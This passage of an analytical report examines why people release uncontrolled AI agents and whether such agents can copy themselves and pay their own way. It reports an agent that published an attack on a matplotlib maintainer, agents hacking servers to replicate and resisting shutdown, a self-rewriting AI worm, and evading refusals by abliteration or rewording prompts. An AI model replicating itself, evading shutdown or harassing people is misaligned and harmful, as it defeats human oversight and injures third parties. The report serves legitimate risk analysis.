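The risk of a catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]. The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If A, B and C each have a probability of 50% and defences would hold 80% of the time, the risk is 7.5%. If alignment research made C impossible, the risk would fall only to 5%, because someone could still do B.

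Even that overstates how much alignment research would help. A person who gives an agent a harmless task and a strong goal of staying on has done C deliberately, and a safer way to build agents helps only if that person chooses to use it. But Bengio expects safe AI systems to help defend against rogue ones, so alignment research could also reduce the risk by making D more likely.

The chance that someone gives an AI a catastrophic instruction depends heavily on how many people have access to it. If each of N people has a probability p of giving one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 100,000, that chance is almost 100% with a million people and about 1% with a thousand. Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. In this example the reduction is closer to a factor of 100, which is still large.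 A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer restrict access to it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, classes the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as malicious use, alongside bioterrorism and propaganda. It has a separate category for cases where people lose control of an AI system because it is hard to control. Its remedies for malicious use therefore focus on people. They include restricting who can access the most dangerous models, making developers legally liable for what their systems do, and requiring developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before they publish its weights.

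The *Overview* predicts that some users will grow attached to chatbots and demand that the chatbots have rights or become autonomous. Someone who released an agent for that reason would mean well, so "malicious" would be the wrong word for them.

Bengio's claims about human motives already apply. His calculation, however, is about superhuman AI, so it does not show that an agent built on one of today's open models would cause a catastrophe.

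### Curiosity, and the agent that attacked a maintainer

Curiosity is the best-documented motive. In late January 2026 Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, and more than 10,000 agents joined in two days, according to Fortune (2026). Most of their owners had little to gain beyond seeing what would happen. However, a Tsinghua University study estimated that 54% of the activity came from humans posing as bots, so the agents did less by themselves than their number suggests.

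In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw and had spent time on Moltbook, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in any submission, as he explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent then researched him and published an 1,100-word attack on his character.

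The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh published the operator's account on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't reach the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

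The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and answer comments, and to set its own reminders for these tasks. It was also supposed to keep a blog so that the operator could read about its work without getting messages from it. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described supervising it with replies of five to ten words.

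According to this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. (One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a missing "not".) After the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The agent's personality came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The instructions encouraged the agent to edit the file as it learned. The operator did not keep track of the changes and did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared, so either the operator or the agent may have written them.

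The operator is anonymous and no outsider has seen the agent's full records, but some evidence supports the account. The agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests a program working without much help. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

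*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists the attack among three recent cases of AI systems turning on people or disobeying them, but does not mention the operator, who had come forward more than a month before. The omission matters because the operator could have stopped the agent but let it run for six days. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The agent's GitHub account became inactive soon after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

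The operator had therefore deliberately launched an agent without supervision, but could still control it. The same attitude could be much more dangerous with a more capable model. Someone who wants to see what an agent does when left alone has a reason not to interfere, even when interfering would prevent harm.

### Profit, crime and war

Money is the other well-documented motive, as the crypto agents show. But someone who launches an agent for profit needs to give up only some control over it. The owner needs the agent to keep sending money back, but may prefer to know little about how it earns that money. Notoriety can also be profitable. Within two hours of the Rathbun story spreading online, somebody had created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent were probably responsible, but the next operator may have noticed that a scandal creates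 a chance to sell tokens.

There is less evidence about criminals. Some already use uncensored models, which are useful to them because the models do what they want. An agent that ignored its user might attack the wrong target, keep the proceeds or attract the police. A criminal would gain from giving up control of an agent only if distancing himself from the crime mattered more to him than that control.

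Governments might also release an uncontrolled AI deliberately, as a weapon for cyberwar. *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, suggests that such an agent could hide which country it came from and take risks that human operators would avoid. These reasons are plausible, but they are not evidence that any government has done it. An agent that its own government cannot recall may also keep attacking after a ceasefire. Bengio mentions armed forces that build agents for cyberwar, but he treats this as a way for a rogue AI to arise by accident, since an AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might take steps that its commanders never intended.

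### The wish to destroy

Some people want to kill on a vast scale. In 1995 members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. According to the *Overview*, they wanted to bring about the end of the world. The cult is good evidence that a group with money and technical skill can have this aim, so Bengio's genocidal human has a real precedent.

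It is much harder to estimate how many people would do this. The *Overview* notes that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population. That would be more than 200 million people worldwide, and hardly any of them attempt mass murder, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would launch a destructive agent. The *Overview* also suggests that people who lose their livelihoods to automation may want revenge. Bengio adds anger at injustice, hatred, conspiracy theories and psychotic episodes. All of these have led to violence before, though mostly on a scale limited by what one person could do.

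For someone who wants to cause destruction, an agent that takes orders should be a better weapon than an uncontrolled one, because the attacker can redirect it when a plan fails. Giving up control makes more sense for someone who expects to die or go to prison and wants the attack to continue, or who has no particular plan and hopes the agent will think of one. ChaosGPT's instructions, for example, left the agent to come up with a plan.

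### The belief that AI should succeed humanity

Some people in the AI industry would accept AI replacing humanity, and a few look forward to it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them AI successionists. They think AI could become more valuable than humans, and that it would then be wrong to hold it back for our sake.

The best-known of them is Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's summary of a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, reports that Sutton compares creating AI to having a child and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off. He thinks it would be OK for humanity to disappear if it were really holding the universe back. The *Overview* quotes him as saying that "we should not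 resist succession" and reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called insisting on human control "speciesist".

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, organises symposia about creating what he calls a worthy successor to humanity. At one in New York in September 2025, he told the audience that humanity carries the flame of consciousness and may not be its best carrier. Afterwards, one guest, a researcher from a major AI company, cheerfully told a Vox reporter that he was okay with humans not surviving, because AI systems learned from human writing, so something of the human spirit would live on.

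Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Journal that few people hold this view but that they have great influence. Vox says the view is not fringe and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. But attendees did not necessarily share the view. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued there that AI should remain a tool.

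People can also approve of AI succession without being willing to release an uncontrolled agent. Faggella wants a successor so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. An agent that runs on a rented server and promotes a meme coin doesn't meet that standard. If it caused a disaster, governments might well restrict the research that successionists hope will produce a better one. Faggella evidently disapproves of some routes to succession, since his interview with Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (January 2026) has a segment on scenarios to avoid.

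None of the successionists quoted by Vox or Landymore says he has launched such an agent or plans to. A biologist at the New York gathering came closest. He hoped to ask a future AI system how best to merge with humans, then "take it off the leash" and let it control its own evolution, but he described no plan to do so.

Sutton's remark about the button is more directly relevant to shutdown. Anyone who finds the comparison with a child convincing has a moral reason to build an AI that nobody can turn off, even if they don't want humanity to disappear. So far this belief seems more likely to influence how researchers at AI companies think about control than to produce a rogue agent on someone's home computer. But Bengio's argument requires only one person who takes the belief literally, and that person need not be well known.

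### The Rogue Replication scenario

*Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario in which people act on all these motives at once. It is a variant of AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, and departs from the original in mid-2026. Early in 2026, in the variant, a company develops the first AI able to copy itself across rented computers. About six months later, someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others give it missions and some cryptocurrency to start with.

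By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue agents are running. About 70% seek money, often illegally, and most of these pay part of it to the people who launched them. Another 20% conduct cyberwarfare and started out with government resources. Another 7% have various other aims, such as helping people or spreading a message. The remaining 3% are destructive, and some of these were launched by curious people repeating the ChaosGPT experiment.

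These shares describe the agents still running, which may differ greatly from the agents people launched. An agent that earns money can pay for more copies of itself, while one that attacks power stations earns nothing and draws most of the effort to shut agents down. The destructive share could therefore be small even if many people launched destructive agents. It would still be about 3,000 agents. In the story, they hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks fail. They do the most damage in areas that human criminals seldom attack, such as disaster relief, because the defences there are weaker.

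The scenario also uses "rogue" broadly. Its total includes many money-making agents that still follow their owners' instructions, on the grounds that nobody can reliably control them. A stricter definition would make the total smaller.

By early October 2026, some of the scenario's conditions had been met. Open models such as Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models, and the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown that AI agents could do serious hacking without being asked to. But no known case involved the scenario's main event, a population of agents copying themselves faster than governments can shut them down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which could stop them once it had traced them. Spore.fun's agents had needed a lot of human help to multiply, and none of their offspring lasted.

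Some rogue agents may be running unnoticed, since concealment would help them survive. But it is hard to believe that 100,000 are, given that in the scenario governments rush to assemble teams to hunt the agents within months and the public briefly panics. The forecast was probably wrong about how soon an open model could support itself and multiply, or about how many people would want to launch one. The known cases don't show which.

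The percentages are one author's judgement about an imagined population, not measurements, and evidence from real launches only partly supports them. Money is a common motive in both the scenario and the real launches. Curiosity accounts for many of the real cases but only a very small share of the scenario's totals. There is no public evidence that governments have launched agents they cannot recall.

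### Would controlled AI systems keep rogue ones in check?

One objection is that rogue AIs would be badly outnumbered. Most people don't want to cause a disaster, so companies, governments and ordinary users would be using many more AIs for other purposes. An imaginary critic in Bengio's FAQ raises this objection and adds that restricting access to AI would weaken the defenders. Bengio agrees that having many varied, safe AI systems would help, as long as they are about as intelligent as the rogue one.

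His main worry is that a developer could discover an improvement that makes one system far more intelligent than all the others, which would be like dynamite in the hands of whoever controlled it. This is a reason to worry about leading laboratories, but it applies much less to derivatives of open models. An agent built from a published model would start with no advantage in intelligence, because anyone can download the same model to defend themselves and the best closed models are usually ahead.

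An uncontrolled AI might not need an advantage over well-behaved AI systems if attacking is easier than defending. The *Overview* argues that this is the case for engineered pandemics. A virus spreads by itself. Omicron, a variant of Covid-19, infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection. Even ten thousand well-behaved AI systems would not make a vaccine arrive before the infection. On hacking, Bengio doubts that current defences, which look for individual pieces of human-written malicious code, would cope with AI systems launching a great variety of attacks at once.

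Large numbers of attackers also strain good defences. Suppose defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each of the scenario's 3,000 destructive agents. If the outcomes are independent, they have only about a 5% chance of stopping them all. Most of the agents that got through would do limited damage, so this matters mainly if a single success can be catastrophic, as with a pandemic. The outcomes would also not really be independent, because agents running the same open model are likely to share its weaknesses, and a defender with a copy of the model can look for those weaknesses before meeting any of the agents.

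## Can open models copy themselves to other machines?

Some open models can copy themselves to another machine without human help, and in 2026 researchers showed that a few can also break into that machine first. In these experiments, the machines were undefended and easy to break into, and the researchers had told the agents to spread.

To copy itself, an agent needs access to a second machine, where it must transfer its weights and harness, install the software that runs the model, and start the copy. An agent built on a closed model can copy only its harness, so the original and the copy would both stop if the company providing the model cut off access.

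### Copying to a machine the agent may use

In the first experiments, the researchers gave the agent access to a second machine. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported early results in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B copied itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine.

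The Fudan researchers then tested 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They told each agent to replicate itself and gave it login details for the second machine, but did not tell it how. A trial succeeded if the copy was running at the end and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times.

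The "second machine" was a sealed-off part of the same physical server, with a graphics processor ready for use, so the agents didn't have to find a suitable computer or send their weights across the internet. But they had to work out how their own software fitted together, and the researchers had left some necessary packages off the list to test whether the agents would detect the omission.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their own models around the same time and found the models could complete only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests did not show everything the models could do, but the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check.

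RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the steps of self-copying separately: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting them up on a new machine, and staying there. In RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of succeeding on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts. Ten attempts is generous, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. RepliBench also doesn't test whether an agent can do all the steps in a row, and an agent that can do each one separately may fail to do so.

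### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research published an experiment in which the agent had to obtain the login details by hacking. Air and colleagues built four small web applications, each with one common security flaw. The agent knew the application's address but not the flaw. Anyone who exploited the flaw could find a username and password for the whole server. Real applications rarely expose these, so a real attacker would usually need further steps.

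The researchers tracked eight milestones. To break in, the agent had to find the application, get the login details, log in to the server and gain full control of it. To copy itself, it had to find its own model files, transfer the weights, start the model on the new machine and get a reply from it. A run counted as a success only if the copy replied.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Share of all runs | Share of runs attempted |
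|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |

The two closed models could not copy themselves, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results show how well a more skilled agent can install an open model. Air and colleagues treat these results as an estimate of what open models will be able to do later.

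Copying was often harder than breaking in. GPT-5, an older model in the same study, gained full control of the server in 45 of 47 attempts but never got a model running on it. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 runs, but in half of them it didn't start the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. Qwen3.6-27B almost always started the second agent and transferred the weights, but in 11 of 27 cases it could not start the model. When a run failed after the second agent had started, Air and colleagues say the cause was usually that the transfer timed out or the agent ran out of room for text. A better harness might fix both problems, so the success rates may understate what these models can do.

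Success rates are also rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it attempted, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The study came too early to include Kimi K3. A stronger open model would probably do better, although the largest ones need more hardware, so they could copy themselves to fewer machines.

The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India to test whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed the prompt on. The new copy attacked the third machine. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, exploiting a different flaw each time. The researchers stopped the chain there, while the last copy was still working.

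This chain shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, as Qwen3.6-27B had in the main test, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. The researchers also made the next target appear under the same name on every machine, so no copy had to search for one.

### What refusals change

Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and made nine working copies in the other 47. It succeeded in 7% of all runs, but in 19% of those it attempted. An uncensored derivative that attempted all 124 runs and succeeded in 19% of them would have made about 24 copies. Removing the refusals could make the model more than twice as likely to copy itself without making it more skilled.

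This estimate assumes that the model would do as well in the runs it refused as in those it attempted. That may be wrong, because the prompts varied in how they described the task and how much they told the agent about what to copy. If the model refused some prompts more often than others, the attempted runs are not a fair sample. Abliteration could also make the model worse at long tasks.

Another part of the study gives some reason for doubt. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked a second application with a different flaw, they never refused in 114 runs but produced only ten working copies, a 9% rate that is closer to the 7% than to the 19%. The comparison is imperfect because the second application was easier to break into and most of the failures came later, during the copying. The numbers are also small enough for chance to explain much of the gap. A direct test would give the original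 model and an abliterated version the same prompts.

The gain from removing refusals depends on the model. Qwen3.6-27B refused so rarely that removing its refusals would raise its success rate only from 27% to about 33%, on the same assumption. Someone using Qwen3.5-122B would do better to switch to the unmodified Qwen3.6-27B than to keep the larger model and remove its refusals. The smaller model also needs one graphics processor instead of two.

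Refusals matter more in a chain that nobody supervises, because a single refusal can end it. Against a third set of targets, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs. If refusals at different steps were independent, a chain of three steps would avoid them all only about 1% of the time, before counting technical failures. But Air and colleagues suspect that the made-up name of the target application caused many of the 327 refusals, and they found that describing the task differently could be enough to avoid one.

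### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, exploited a flaw that could have been fixed months earlier with an available patch. An ordinary worm can use only the attacks its author gave it, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit.

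In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm that works out how to attack each machine it reaches (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The team ran the worm on an unaltered open model from 2025 that fits on one large graphics processor. In each of 15 seven-day trials, they released the worm into a sealed network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and household devices.

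On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws the worm correctly identified on average. Individual attempts to take control succeeded only 44% of the time, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code. The worm spread anyway because other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

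The worm took about five days to reach half the network. This is slow for a worm, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it gives defenders more time to respond, but they expect such worms to spread faster as models and hardware improve.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April or May 2026, after the model was trained. The harness gave the model published information about the flaws, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Filtering a model's training data may do little to prevent hacking, because a harness can supply the missing information.

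A copy of this worm was usually less complete than one of Palisade's. Of the 33 machines, 28 had no graphics processor, so a copy on one of them consisted of the harness alone, which sent queries to a model elsewhere. The other five were supposed to run the model themselves. But the researchers didn't have enough processors to run 15 networks at once, so in the main runs every copy used a shared pool of processors outside the network. Shutting down that pool would have left every copy in these runs without a model, although the paper says nobody could stop the worm by shutting down a single point.

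The team tested the missing step separately, giving the worm full control of a machine with a suitable processor. In 22 of 32 attempts, the worm set up a working model and a copy of itself that used the model. The parts therefore work, but no run combined them across a whole network.

Much of the worm's ability to copy itself came from the harness. Palisade had used general-purpose harnesses, whereas the Toronto team wrote special tools to package, install and start the worm. Without these tools, the model kept making errors during installation. The team withheld details that would help someone else build the worm, so repeating the work would take a good deal of engineering. But once one person had built the harness, others could use it, as ChaosGPT's author used Auto-GPT.

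Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or copy attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers had anticipated that it might disable any safeguard it could reach, so they enforced the network's isolation from outside the simulated machines. Similarly, a stop command in an agent's harness works only as long as the agent cannot edit it.

### Ability and inclination

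These experiments tested whether agents can copy themselves when told to. The evidence on whether they tend to do so without being told is weaker. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Other researchers have put agents in situations where copying would be useful. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), measured how often and how far agents with access to a cluster of computers overused replication. It reports that more than half of 21 models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a harsher test, in which the agent has to keep a service running smoothly while an automated process regularly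 shuts down parts of it to free up resources. An agent that makes too many copies here might have some wish to survive, but it might also just be doing its job with too little regard for the limits.

The Fudan paper has a similar weakness. It says an agent copied itself "without explicit instructions" after reading that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, but the researchers had asked the agent to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade. Copying itself was one way to do that. In another test, they told the agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it set up a background program that restarted it whenever someone shut it down. Each of these results comes from a single case.

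Fine-tuning can change a model's inclination to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. After this training, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without it. Someone could presumably train an open model in a similar way.

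A person who wants an agent to spread can simply tell it to in the prompt. In Palisade's chain, each copy received the original prompt along with the weights, so every copy was also instructed to spread. Evidence about whether models are inclined to spread without being told therefore matters mostly for agents that escape by accident, while the main question for agents launched to spread is whether they are able to.

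### From the laboratory to real networks

Both research teams made success easier than it would be on a real network. Every machine the agents attacked had at least one exploitable flaw, and none had software to detect an attack. In the Toronto network, every machine could also reach every other, a setup many companies avoid.

Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026) quotes experts who disagree about how worried to be. Ari Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security employee, said that organisations that repair their systems at human speed will fall behind. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in testing defences, cautioned that success in a laboratory differs from success in practice. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said self-replication was probably less urgent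 for now than ransomware and stolen passwords.

Hardware is a major obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model needs two expensive graphics processors. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have suitable processors, are reachable from the internet and have flaws the agent can exploit. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre processors shipped in four years, most of them large enough for their model. Suitable hardware is therefore common, but the estimate doesn't show how much of it an agent could break into. The Toronto design would need fewer such machines, since one copy of the model can serve many copies of the harness.

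An agent keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. If the agent succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B does, each copy would need to try more than three suitable targets. On a network where most machines are well maintained, it would spend much of its time trying machines it can't enter.

Defenders might notice such large files being transferred or a processor suddenly becoming busy, but Air and colleagues point out that both are routine in companies that work with AI. They also point out that making a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder.

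No open model is publicly known to have spread this way outside a laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under OpenAI's control once the company had traced them.

An agent with money could rent a machine with the right processor instead of breaking into one. Copying itself there would be much like the task in the Fudan experiments, which the best open models of 2024 completed in seven trials out of ten. The agent would also have to find a willing host and keep paying the rent.

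## What does an agent need to keep running without its maker?

An agent whose maker has gone needs money to pay for its computers, and somewhere else to run if a host removes it. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes how agents could meet these needs. A model first spreads beyond its developer's control. Agents running on it then earn money and buy computing power to run more copies of themselves. To last, they also have to avoid being shut down.

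The developer of an open model completes the first step by publishing the weights, but the later steps are harder. As an example of how agents could earn income, METR gives business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. METR estimates that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million would rent about 9,000 data-centre processors around the clock for a year, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each.

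The estimate shows how much money there is to steal, but not that agents could get 5% of it. They would compete with experienced criminals, and stolen money usually has to pass through banks, which verify their customers' identities. An agent has no legal identity, so it would probably need human accomplices.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April 2026, divides the path to independence into four levels. At level 1, the owner supplies the agent's accounts, computers and money, and can stop it by closing the program or cancelling its passwords. ChaosGPT was at this level.

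At level 2, the agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. It still runs in one place, so the host can shut it down however much money it has. A level 3 agent can rent new machines, move its memory and keys to them, and keep running there without human help. Losing any one machine doesn't stop it, because other copies continue. A level 4 agent also changes its methods and code when a platform bans it or it loses a source of income. It tests each change and reverses the ones that make things worse.

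The paper argues that the technology for all four levels already exists, but acknowledges that no fully self-sovereign agent does. Truth Terminal and Spore.fun are partial examples. Most such projects have depended on a single source of income, usually meme coins, so one change in a platform's policy could ruin them. Level 4 is also technically difficult because an agent that rewrites its own instructions can lose abilities.

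A maker can skip the second level by leaving the agent some money. If the agent costs an assumed $60 a day to run, $10,000 keeps it running for more than five months without any income. Earning income matters mainly for an agent that is meant to run for years or copy itself.

### Can an agent cover its costs?

An agent supports itself if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], is at least as large as its operating cost over the same period:

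E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The five costs are running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the money wasted on failed attempts.

An agent could perhaps just about earn enough to cover its running costs, based on two figures cited in the paper. The AI company MiniMax claims that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. The maker of a blogging agent reported that the agent published over 2,000 posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. With that income and that cost, an agent would have about $5 a day left over.

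But the two figures come from separate cases, and combining them means assuming that one agent could have both. The blogging agent may have cost more than $1 an hour. MiniMax's figure is also a seller's claim and holds only under certain configurations.

An agent may have to pay more if it runs its own copy of an open model so that no model provider can cut it off. At the assumed price of $2.50 an hour, one processor costs $60 a day. One processor is enough for a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B, but Qwen3.5-122B needs two, which would cost $120 a day. If the agent earned as much as the blogging agent, it would lose about $31 a day on the smaller model and $91 on the larger one. To break even on a single processor, it would have to earn $420 a week, more than twice what the blogging agent made.

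An agent could save money by renting a processor only when it had work to do. According to the paper, it only has to find some work that pays more than it costs to do, even if it isn't profitable all the time or at every kind of task.

### What agents earn from real work

The best evidence on whether agents can find such work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test made by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The test uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values them at more than $140,000 in total, or about $583 each on average. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

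*Self-Sovereign Agent* relies on a best score of 2.5%, reported by Mazeika (2025) in *Remote Labor Index*, which is badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November it was 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released the day before, scored almost twice as high as the model in second place.

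The scores allow a rough test of the break-even condition. An agent's expected income from attempting a project is the project's price multiplied by the chance that the client accepts the work. The table shows this income at both the average price and the median price of $200, assuming that clients accept work as often as the judges did and pay the freelancer's price. The last column shows the most that the testers let each model spend on a project. The $150 limit for Fable 5.2 is assumed to be the same as Fable 5's.

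| Model | Score | Expected income at average price | Expected income at median price | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $37 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $32 | $150 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $241 | $83 | $150 |

Only Fable 5.2 would earn more than its limit, and only at the average price. Many projects cost less than the limit, though, so Opus 4.8 may also have covered its costs at that price. The average may be the fairer price because the Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer.

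An agent could do better by choosing jobs that suit it. According to Welingelichte Kringen, models do best at sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports, and finding and organising data. However, clients can ask the same model for a logo directly. As more of them realise this, the price of a logo should fall towards the cost of running the model, and an agent would have little left after paying its own running costs.

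The test also leaves out much of a freelancer's job. The models received the brief and the files, so they did not have to find a client, win the work or answer questions about it. Even Fable 5.2 fell short on 59% of the projects, and a freelancer with that record would soon have trouble getting hired.

An agent may fail to detect its own bad work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to overrate their output, and its automated judge was also too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom with a 3D model that a client who opened the file would see was malformed. It had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model.

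The top five models in the November ranking are all closed. An agent using Fable 5.2 pays Anthropic, which could close the agent's account at any time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Fable 5.2 writes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models were less than a year behind closed ones. If they stay that close, an open model should match Fable 5.2's score before November 2027.

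### Trials of agents at work and in business

Tests in actual workplaces have produced weaker results than the November score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, which published the results. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an attempt to have a model run a business. The blog's author told Fable 5.2 to launch one that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. The newsletter would tell them about upcoming park and water projects before the governments asked for bids. The model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. It also wrote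 a marketing plan and a price list.

That is a sensible product, and few human founders could have researched it so quickly. The $20,000 is a target, not actual sales. It comes to about $55 a day, not quite enough to pay for one processor at the assumed price. The business also had a human owner who could sign contracts and open a bank account.

An agent without an owner would struggle to get paid and to reach customers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that such an agent has no personal identity to show a bank. It could pay for its servers in cryptocurrency, but a customer such as a local equipment dealer would probably want to pay an invoice by bank transfer. A platform that checks identities can also close the agent's account and cut it off from its customers. The agent could hire a person to pass the checks, but that person could take the money, and the police could find them.

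### Making copies faster than people remove them

An agent that can pay its own costs must also survive being shut down. For level 3, *Self-Sovereign Agent* requires that new working copies appear faster than people remove old ones (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

Suppose there are 100 copies of an agent. Each day the copies add 20% to their population, and hosts or authorities remove 25%. (These figures are assumptions.) The population then shrinks by 5% a day, leaving about 21 copies after 30 days and one after 90. If the rates are reversed, it grows by 5% a day, reaching about 430 copies after 30 days and 8,000 after 90.

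Even a shrinking population can create a lot of work for defenders. The original 100 copies would produce about 400 more before the last one disappeared, so defenders would have to remove about 500 in all.

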